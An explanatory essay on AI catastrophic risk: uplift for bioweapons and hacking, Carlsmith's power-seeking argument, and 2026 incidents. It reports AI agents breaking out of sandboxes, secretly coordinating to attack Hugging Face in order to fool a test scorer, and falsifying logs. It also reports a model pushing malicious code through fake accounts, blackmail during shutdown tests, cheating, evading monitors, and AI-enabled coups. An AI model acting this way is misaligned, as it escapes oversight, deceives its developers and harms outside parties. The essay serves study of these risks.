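| 2026 | Laboratory work over eight weeks | 153 novices | No significant difference in completion, modest gains along the way |
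| 2026 | Biology problems on a computer | 57 novices | AI group 4.16 times as accurate |

The 153-person trial is the best evidence so far on practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on participants recruited around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, participants worked alone for four hours a day on laboratory tasks that nobody had taught them how to do. The tasks used a harmless virus and together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

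Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% succeeded with it and 55% without, though chance could explain that gap. People with AI also tended to get further before failing. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

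Since only nine people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Specialists also overestimated the novices. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records, to predict the result beforehand. Hong and colleagues cite forecasts of 12% success without AI and 27% with it.

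Some people took the result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which comes only from practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found another cause in one task, which began with a choice that people could make entirely at a computer. Only 29 people with AI started the practical work with a plan that could have succeeded, and as many as 41% of them completed the task. The original count was that 56 had chosen correctly and only 12 of those had succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the practical work.

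The models had often given bad advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Their finding can't show how people who followed bad plans would have done with good ones. Still, a better model can correct bad advice much more easily than it can teach someone to handle cells, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to what novices could do today.

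Their colleagues Jia, Bostock and Mak, at the biosecurity group SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026). They argue that the simplest route to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. This is the judgment of experienced scientists, who may underestimate how hard those skills are for a beginner, as the forecasters did.

### Work at the computer, and people with training

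AI has made a much larger difference to work done only on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, over eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. But the blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so the novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

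Models working alone often did better than novices using them. An agent that needs less human help could therefore be more dangerous than the trials of novices suggest, at least for the parts of a project done on a computer. The evidence on agents is mixed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites tests in which agents beat the typical expert at several design and automation tasks. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute still struggled to complete one kind of genetic design from start to finish.

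The same review suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices do, because they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. There seems to be no comparable laboratory trial of such people, although they are closer to being able to do harm. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported weapons work (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Vaccine research and weapons research can look alike, so these cases do not show that the scientists meant harm.

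### Why companies added safeguards

Companies added protections before the laboratory results were in. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether its models helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People using Claude Opus 4 did about 2.5 times as well as those without AI, according to the *Threshold Exceedance Framework*. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed its danger threshold, so it released Opus 4 with stricter protections than any earlier model. OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking, calling this a precaution taken without "definitive evidence". Google added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered one of the company's early warnings.

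Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that developers' tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. The tests did make the danger plausible, and Epoch AI thought Anthropic was largely justified in acting. A filter costs a company some money and annoys some honest biologists, but these drawbacks are small compared with the danger, if it is real.

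Specialized biology tools have far fewer protections. A survey cited in the 2026 international report found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards in 3.2% of the 1,196 models in a newer count. That share falls to 1.4% without the frontier general-purpose language models, nearly all of which have safeguards.

The risk is smaller than these figures suggest, because many of the tools could do little harm. A program that predicts whether a drug will dissolve, for example, hardly needs a filter. But another study in the international report rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and found that more than 60% of those were fully open for anyone to copy. The missing protections matter more when an agent can run these tools for a beginner.

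### Hacking and Claude Mythos Preview

AI can supply the missing skill more easily in hacking, where nearly all the work happens on a computer. The international report found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI in attacks. In one intrusion reported in November 2025, AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only for critical decisions. It was less clear whether AI had made attacks more frequent or more severe overall, because better detection could also explain a rise in reported attacks.

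On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. It also offered them up to $100 million in free use.

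Anthropic's researchers were most worried that the model could combine several flaws into a complete attack, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. Outside tests supported much of Anthropic's account, which matters because a company has some reason to advertise how powerful its product is. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The model could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. A month later, a newer version completed both of the institute's simulated attacks, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It succeeded in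 three of ten attempts at one that no model had completed before.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a software flaw from exploiting it to break into a system. On about 15 tests, which mostly measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was roughly 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

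The gain in finding flaws was harder to judge. After the model's release, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organizations rose, and in May it was 262% above its 2025 monthly level. But the organizations were also spending much more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that money. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's clearest advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered, which can still save people a lot of time.

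### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A software company that finds a flaw can send one patch to every customer within hours, and the flaw then stays fixed. The same model that would help an attacker search for the next flaw can help the company find it first. In the long run this should favour defenders, especially large companies with money and early access to the best models.

The transition could be much worse. Attackers can learn from an update what was wrong with the old version, and a model that is good at exploiting flaws lets them use that knowledge sooner. If 1,000 hospitals run the same program and 90% of them update it within a month, 100 are still exposed when the month ends. Epoch AI expects that if models like Mythos became widely available, organizations would have to repair flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. Hospitals also have to check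 that an AI security tool will not break their systems, while criminals can try new tools without that concern.

Defenders mostly need to find flaws, while attackers need to exploit them, so a model that improves mainly at exploitation probably helps attackers more at first. It also helps defenders somewhat, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

Biological attacks are harder to defend against because, as Amodei points out, a pathogen spreads on its own and the human body can't be updated like software. AI could speed up vaccine design much more than the testing, manufacturing and delivery that follow. An attacker's laboratory work is also slow, which gives some protection, but only until one attempt succeeds. Cleaner indoor air and screening of synthetic DNA orders could shift the balance towards defence, but they would have to be in place before an outbreak.

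Cyberattacks and biological attacks also differ in their worst outcomes. Anthropic puts the cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, and an attack on hospitals or a power grid could kill people, but engineers can usually restore a computer from a backup. Biology is therefore the more likely route to deaths in the millions, although hacking is the more immediate danger and AI's help with it is better documented.

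### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview because it ran the model on computers it controlled. Other developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model with no company watching for suspicious requests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

Users can also remove the protections. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of one of Meta's models for less than $200. Many open models have weak protections to begin with. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the most cautious closed model refused almost every dangerous biology question, but the best open one refused fewer than half.

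SecureBio also estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones in ability. If the gap is similar in hacking, a restricted release like Project Glasswing leaves time to repair a lot of software. In biology, four months would be far too short to develop new vaccines or fit better ventilation in every school.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that open models spread power more widely and let outsiders do safety research, and that keeping some models closed could concentrate a lot of power. A small hospital can also use an open model on its own computers to check its software, without asking a company for permission. In 2024 a US government review concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open models, but recommended that officials prepare to act if models became more capable. Nobody has yet seen widespread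 catastrophic misuse of open models, though for most of their history they were much weaker than they are now.

Developers often ask how much danger a new model would add to what people can already download. Before releasing its Beam model, the company Reflection tested whether Beam helped novices plan a biological weapon more than Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the study, which was too small to give a statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work. This comparison is reasonable for a single release, but if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass the test while the total danger keeps growing.

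Removing dangerous material from the training data may work better than training a finished model to refuse, because the model then contains less dangerous information. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence for this, but describes protections for open models as still immature. Someone with the right data could also train a model on the material its developer left out.

### What would settle the dispute

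Repeating the 2025 laboratory trial with current models would help most. If the share of novices who finished with AI were still about 5%, the case that practical skill is a lasting barrier would be much stronger. If 30% finished with AI and 6% without, a trial of the same size would easily detect the difference, and few people could still call the danger speculative. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials every six months and says that skilled staff are scarcer than money.

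It also recommends starting to design trials with experts, which would be harder to run. Researchers would need to use harmless substitutes to test whether AI helps trained biologists with the steps that have defeated earlier attackers, and publish nothing a real attacker could use. Even a good trial would leave out much of a real plot, such as buying materials without attracting attention, so it could overstate or understate the danger.

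Hacking leaves more evidence in the real world. Investigators can measure how quickly attackers exploit a flaw after its fix becomes public, and how many organizations they reach before those organizations update. If attackers got faster and reached more organizations each time a more capable model became widely available, that would suggest that they were gaining more than defenders. Researchers could also test whether a new model is better at finding flaws by giving it and an older one the same budget and the same software. The agents that attacked outside companies unprompted in the summer of 2026 show that hacking ability is dangerous even without a malicious user, but their attacks provide little evidence of how many criminals could use it.

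A few years without a biological attack would not show that AI had left the risk unchanged. If AI raised the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 5%, there would still be a 77% chance of seeing no attack in five years, compared with 95% at 1%. Trials are more informative, but they take time. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. By November, researchers had found that newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had held the novices back. GovAI therefore advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they urgently need them.

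## Whether AI systems could escape human control

Even without misuse, AI systems might act against the wishes of everyone, including their developers, in ways that nobody can correct. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is almost certain to happen if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods. In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the argument into steps, estimated how likely each one was, and arrived at a much lower probability. Readers who disagree with his estimate can see which step they reject.

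### Why an AI might seek power

The argument does not require an AI to be conscious or to hate anyone. It runs roughly as follows.

1. People build capable agents that make plans. Companies want AI that can carry out a project as well as answer questions about it, and this takes systems that can predict what their actions will lead to.
2. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and impossible to reach after a shutdown. An agent whose job is to keep a website running can do it better with more computers, and cannot do it at all if someone switches it off. It would therefore have a reason to prevent a shutdown even if nobody had given it any wish to survive.
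3. Training may produce goals that nobody intended. Developers reward behaviour, which shapes a system's goals only indirectly.
4. Such systems could gain power on a large scale. A developer can run many copies of an AI at once, and the copies could work together. If people tried to stop them, the copies would have a reason to resist.

Carlsmith contrasts this with plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns, which can do terrible damage but do not resist efforts to clean up.

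Some writers support the argument by pointing out that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans, a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also had no part in designing humans, whereas people can decide how to train an AI and what to let it do.

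An AI with imperfect goals can still be safe in practice if it avoids seeking power in the situations it actually meets. Developers can limit both those situations and the AI's abilities. For example, a model that schedules hospital appointments might have learned very odd goals, but without internet access it might never get a chance to act on them. However, customers will pay more for agents with wider abilities and more freedom to use them.

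### How Carlsmith reached 5%

Carlsmith turned the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070. He gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier claims were true.

| Claim | Probability | Running total | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that beats the best humans at some powerful skills, such as science or hacking, and that plans and understands how power would help it | 65% | 65% | AI may progress more slowly |
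| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | Collections of specialized tools might do the same work |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build a version that would, but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Training and testing might remove most of the problem |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller failures might prompt people to act in time |
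| This grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | People might regain control even after such a disaster |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | A future that people no longer control might still be good |

The total comes from multiplying the six probabilities: 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 is about 0.05. The 40% chance of an AI takeover in the fifth row applies only if AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith published the 5% figure in April 2021 and had raised his estimate to more than 10% by May 2022.

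He asks readers not to put too much trust in these numbers. Splitting the argument into more claims can lower the answer, because many people hesitate to call any uncertain claim very likely. Someone who never gave a claim more than 80% would get at most 26% from six claims, but could get 51% from three. A catastrophe could also happen without all six claims being true, so he treats his total as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. He also notes that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, and that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

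The first two claims are much less doubtful in 2026 than they were in 2021. Companies sell agents that plan, and some models are better at hacking than all but the most skilled people. Treating both claims as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other numbers gives about 10%. This is not a new estimate, because the evidence since 2021 also affects the other four claims. People disagree most about the third claim, which is about how hard it is to train a capable agent that does not seek power.

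### Amodei's objection and the replies

Amodei thinks the danger is real but denies that theory alone can show that it is inevitable or even probable. He thinks people who do not build AI every day underestimate how often clean-sounding stories about it turn out to be wrong. The usual argument is that a model trained on many different tasks will learn that power helps with all of them, and will then seek power in the real world. Amodei objects that this assumes the model pursues one narrow goal by whatever means work best.

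Anthropic's researchers have found that models learn a wide range of humanlike characters from human writing, and that later training seems mostly to select among them. In one experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated, apparently concluded that it must be a "bad person", and began to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help them understand the training tasks. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted either the problem or the solution from a general theory of power-seeking.

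Amodei has a broader worry that models behave strangely for many reasons, and that some of this behaviour will be both persistent and destructive. For instance, a model might conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players. In another experiment, researchers told Claude that they were going to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Models from other developers often did the same. Critics call such experiments artificial because they push a model towards bad behaviour. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers will notice only afterwards.

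Mowshowitz argues in *On the Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that Amodei has misdescribed the people he disagrees with. Power helps with almost any goal, so it makes no difference whether an AI has one narrow goal or a complicated set of them. A malaria charity and a car company have little in common, but both need money. Yudkowsky, whom a commenter quotes in the same discussion, says he uses the example of an AI that wants only paper clips because it is easier to explain. An AI that wanted paper clips and staples would behave in much the same way. Mowshowitz also expects a model's quirks to disappear as it becomes more capable, because they are ways of coping with its limitations.

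These replies show that power would be useful to many possible AI systems, but not that training will produce systems that seek it. A programming agent might be able to work out that taking over more computers would help it finish a program, and still just write the program, because its training has shaped it to think about code when asked for code. But developers also want agents that keep going when a task is hard, and an agent that never gives up may start to consider methods its developers never intended, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

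### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, could hack. It reduced the models' safeguards to find the limits of their abilities and ran them in an isolated environment with no direct access to the internet. The models got onto the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for information that would help them cheat on the test (OpenAI, 2026).

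OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and the safety group Redwood Research spend six days examining the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. In five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

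The incident began because some of the test's tasks were mistakenly impossible, and agents given one started looking for a way to cheat. Within hours they found a way that would have worked, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check their logs and disqualify them. So they put enormous effort into fooling or tampering with the scorer. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, which was mainly meant to find out how the scorer worked.

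The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. They also falsified small parts of the records in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers examined. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, since they were trying to fool a program.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realize that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. It later traced about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI has since said that agents had been using similar message boards during training since May.

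The incident is good evidence for the second step of the power-seeking argument. Nobody told the agents to gain access to other computers, recruit allies or alter their own records, but they did all three because it seemed useful for passing a test. The incident is weaker evidence that training gives AI lasting ambitions. OpenAI describes the agents as "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal, and an agent that will do almost anything to pass a test may not seek power after the test ends.

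The July incident also weakens the hope that AI systems would keep one another in check, as rival people and companies do. Amodei already doubted this because developers train their models in similar ways, so the models could fail together. In July, agents that should not have been able to communicate were cooperating within hours. However, they all came from one company, and the internal prototype accounted for most of the activity, so the incident provides little evidence about whether one company's agents would help another's.

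Wijk and colleagues had only a partial view. OpenAI set the scope of their investigation, excluding its safeguards and its plans to fix them, and could remove non-public information from their report. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to rely on AI agents to read most of them, and the agents were often unreliable.

### Other incidents in 2026

A similar incident occurred in the same month, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the model's safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. AISI (2026) says that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created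 fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. The attempt did no real-world harm.

On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment and reached an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch also failed. OpenAI paused training, as it had in July. The company had strengthened its security after July, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, describes those upgrades as insufficient.

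Some agents also overstepped without escaping. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), Condon reports that OpenAI was reviewing several cases from the summer in which agents searching federal websites did things nobody had asked for. One agent took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The agents do not appear to have disclosed anything secret.

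The July incidents are a poor guide to how often a customer's agent will misbehave. Researchers had removed safeguards and asked the models to hack, so it is less surprising that some hacked the wrong target. The government cases are more relevant to ordinary use, though they caused much less damage.

Carlsmith expected a good number of "warning shots" like these before any trillion-dollar disaster. He gave that disaster a 65% chance rather than a higher one partly because he hoped people would respond to the warnings adequately. The September escape shows that OpenAI's first response was inadequate. But OpenAI deactivated the prototype involved in July, encrypted it and restricted access. People could still correct the system once they knew what it had done.

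### Sandbox and cheating tests

Newer models behave much better in tests. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach, and counted how often they used login details or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, released five months later, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

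Gray Swan, a security startup, measures how often agents cheat on tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) covers 25 scenarios, and the rates vary enormously.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

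The three models with the lowest cheating rates are also among the most capable in the world, so cheating does not simply increase with ability. This counts against the idea that training capable agents inevitably makes them unruly. The results are less reassuring about the industry as a whole, because customers can already choose an agent that cheats half the time, and Carlsmith expects the least responsible developers to use risky systems first and pressure everyone else to follow.

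A low rate of cheating can also produce many incidents. If agents carried out a million tasks like Gray Swan's, a rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 cases. The real rate should be lower, because testers choose situations where a model is more likely to cheat, but companies will soon run far more than a million tasks.

AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the program that looks for cheating can miss some of it. In one of the institute's hacking tests, a mistake had made the task impossible, as in ExploitGym. The model tried to break into the institute's own systems by running code on an outside service, and set off a security alert. Two cases do not prove a pattern, but they suggest that developers should check how an agent behaves when it cannot succeed and reward it for admitting failure.

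These tests measure what models do when nobody asks them to break the rules. AISI also tested how well models could escape from a simulated sandbox when told to, while a monitoring program checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, according to Phoenix Technology's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. When it did try to escape the weakest sandbox, it got out without triggering an alert 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Counting refusals, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs.

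Mythos 5.2 seems much less inclined than Mythos 5 to escape, but better able than earlier models to do it unnoticed. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complicated actions. Still, if models keep getting better at escaping, safety will depend more and more on their not being inclined to, and inclination is much harder to measure than ability.

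### When models suspect a test

Most of the reassuring evidence comes from tests, and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

If 100 out of 1,000 models would do something dangerous given a real opportunity, a test that catches 95% of them leaves five among the 905 that pass, or about one in 180. But if each dangerous model recognizes the test 96% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, the test catches about four and leaves 96 among the 996 that pass. Nearly one in ten of those would be dangerous, almost the same proportion as before the test.

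Real models may not be like this. A model that mentions a possible test may behave no differently, just as an office worker who wonders whether an odd email is a security drill may handle it properly either way. Testers can separately examine the trials where the model voiced no suspicion, but 1,000 trials would yield only about 40 of these, which gives a one in three chance of revealing something the model does once in a hundred trials. A model could also suspect a test without writing it down.

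An experiment Amodei describes gives some direct evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's researchers altered a model's internal workings so that it would take a test for the real thing, and it then behaved worse. This does not show how much of the improvement in Mythos 5.2 comes from recognizing tests. Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested in scenarios like the July exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

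Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

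A developer therefore cannot dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model thought the situation was fake, since it might make the same mistake with a real hospital's computers. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment.

Developers can also monitor agents while they work, often by having another AI read the agents' written reasoning. In July those records let outside researchers work out why so many agents had joined the attack. But models are getting better at working without written reasoning. Without writing any steps, GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, Phoenix Technology reports, while the best earlier model that AISI tested managed problems of about six minutes. An agent that can plan for the equivalent of 40 minutes without leaving a record gives a monitor much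 less to read.

### What the evidence leaves open

Today's agents can get out of environments that their developers believed were secure and cooperate for days before anyone understands what they are doing. This is far from a permanent loss of control. To escape permanently, an AI would have to keep its computing power while companies and governments tried to take it away, and it would need an aim that outlasted a single task. The agents in July were persistent but apparently had no such aim.

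Stronger models might never acquire one. The fall from 39% to 3.1% in five months could mean that developers were learning to train agents that respect limits, or that the models were learning to recognize tests. These explanations lead to very different predictions about a system that could do much more damage. Carlsmith's 40% for the third claim looks too high if the training is working, but if models are recognizing tests, developers have lost one of their best ways of finding out whether agents respect limits.

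To tell whether Mythos 5.2 rarely broke the rules because of better training or because it recognized the test, Anthropic could, for example, repeat its earlier experiment on each new model, altering the model internally so that it takes the sandbox test for real work. If Mythos 5.2 still broke the rules in about 3% of scenarios, better training would be the more likely explanation. If the rate jumped to 30%, the earlier low rate would have been mostly an effect of the test.

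Outside auditors could also examine a random sample of agents' ordinary work and count how often the agents exceed their permissions. Protecting customers' privacy would complicate this, but a model doing a real company's accounts is less likely to identify the work as a test. In another kind of test, one team would train a model to pursue a hidden goal, and a second team would try to find it. Amodei compares looking inside a model to opening a working watch to look for a part that is about to fail. If the second team kept finding the hidden goal as models became more capable, developers would have much more reason to trust their own inspections.

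Investigations of real incidents would also help with the third claim. METR has called for independent inquiries into their root causes, and the July inquiry could not examine OpenAI's safeguards. A fuller inquiry might show which part of the training produced agents that would attack another company rather than report that a task was impossible.

None of this would fully settle what a system able to take over would do, since, as Yudkowsky and Soares stress, nobody can safely give it a real chance to try. But it could still change Carlsmith's estimates substantially. His later estimate of more than 10% would be hard to defend if several generations of more capable models behaved equally well in tests and in real work. It would look too low if systems kept escaping after each round of repairs, especially if each escape took longer to discover than the last.

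## Whether AI could concentrate power or slowly displace human decisions

An AI that never breaks a rule could still contribute to a catastrophe. A small group might use obedient AI to seize power. Even if no one seizes power, people might gradually lose influence because governments and companies no longer need their work.

### How a small group could seize power

Nobody can seize power alone. A general needs soldiers to occupy the television station, and a president who cancels an election needs police and officials to cooperate. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

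A head of state could use AI to concentrate power openly. If an army replaced most of its drone crews and military police with AI that follows the president's orders, the AI would carry out an order even if officers resigned because they thought it was illegal.

Someone at an AI company could seize power secretly by training a model to behave lawfully in every test while remaining loyal to them. If the army, the police and the tax office all bought that model, that person would have a loyal workforce inside all three. Models increasingly help to build their successors, so a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next.

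A few people might also have the best AI to themselves for a while. With millions of copies working on strategy, hacking and weapons, the head of a company or government project could do planning that once took a ministry, and opponents would have nothing comparable. Anthropic had good reasons to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, but its decision also showed that a single company can choose who gets a dangerous ability first.

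Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to forbid AI from helping with coups, and to require military AI to obey the law even when a commander wants to break it. Under their proposals, independent auditors would search models for hidden loyalties, and tighter security would make it harder for one insider to tamper with training. Armies would buy AI from several suppliers. Developers would share their strongest systems with several independent bodies so no leader had sole use of them.

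Buying from several suppliers is the easiest of these to check. A hidden loyalty is much harder to find, for the same reasons as any other hidden goal. Some of the people who would have to adopt the rules are also in the best position to break them.

### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. People have some explicit means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Being needed also gives them leverage that doesn't depend on law. For example, an employer may keep a factory safe both because inspectors require it and because injured workers can't produce goods.

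If AI could do nearly all jobs better and more cheaply, much of this leverage would disappear. Companies would need fewer workers, and falling wages would give them less reason to make what ordinary people want. They might earn more by selling computing power to other companies. Governments would need fewer taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

Culture too has always depended on people to repeat its stories and beliefs. Movements that ruined their followers' lives therefore tended to die out. AI could write, select and spread ideas even if no one believed them, so harmful ideas might last longer.

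AI could slowly displace human decisions even if no one wants it to. A bank that keeps human loan officers may lose business to one that uses AI, so its managers replace the officers even if they would prefer not to. Each bank's decision is reasonable but leaves people with a little less say over who gets a loan.

People normally use one part of society to correct another. When factories mistreated workers, for example, newspapers exposed the abuse and legislatures passed labour laws. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this would stop working if people lost influence over every part of society at once. Companies that had grown rich from AI could pay for lobbying and shape the media, and a government that depended on them for revenue would have little reason to resist.

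The result might be comfortable at first. People could own a shrinking share of the economy and still be richer than they are today, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer secure basic necessities. The first could lead to the second, because people without influence would have no way to protect their standard of living.

### A government that lives on AI taxes

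Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, including $60 billion from taxes on wages. Half the workforce then strikes for three months over an unpopular decision. The treasury loses $7.5 billion, which is an eighth of the year's wage taxes and 7.5% of its total revenue. Hospitals and ports also stop working, so ministers have strong reasons to negotiate.

Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. The government now collects $200 billion, but only $10 billion comes from taxes on wages. The same strike costs it $1.25 billion, or about 0.6% of its revenue, and the hospitals and ports stay open. The government is twice as rich and could afford to treat its citizens better, but citizens have much less power to make it do so. If the AI companies threatened to move abroad, ministers would probably put the companies' demands ahead of the citizens'.

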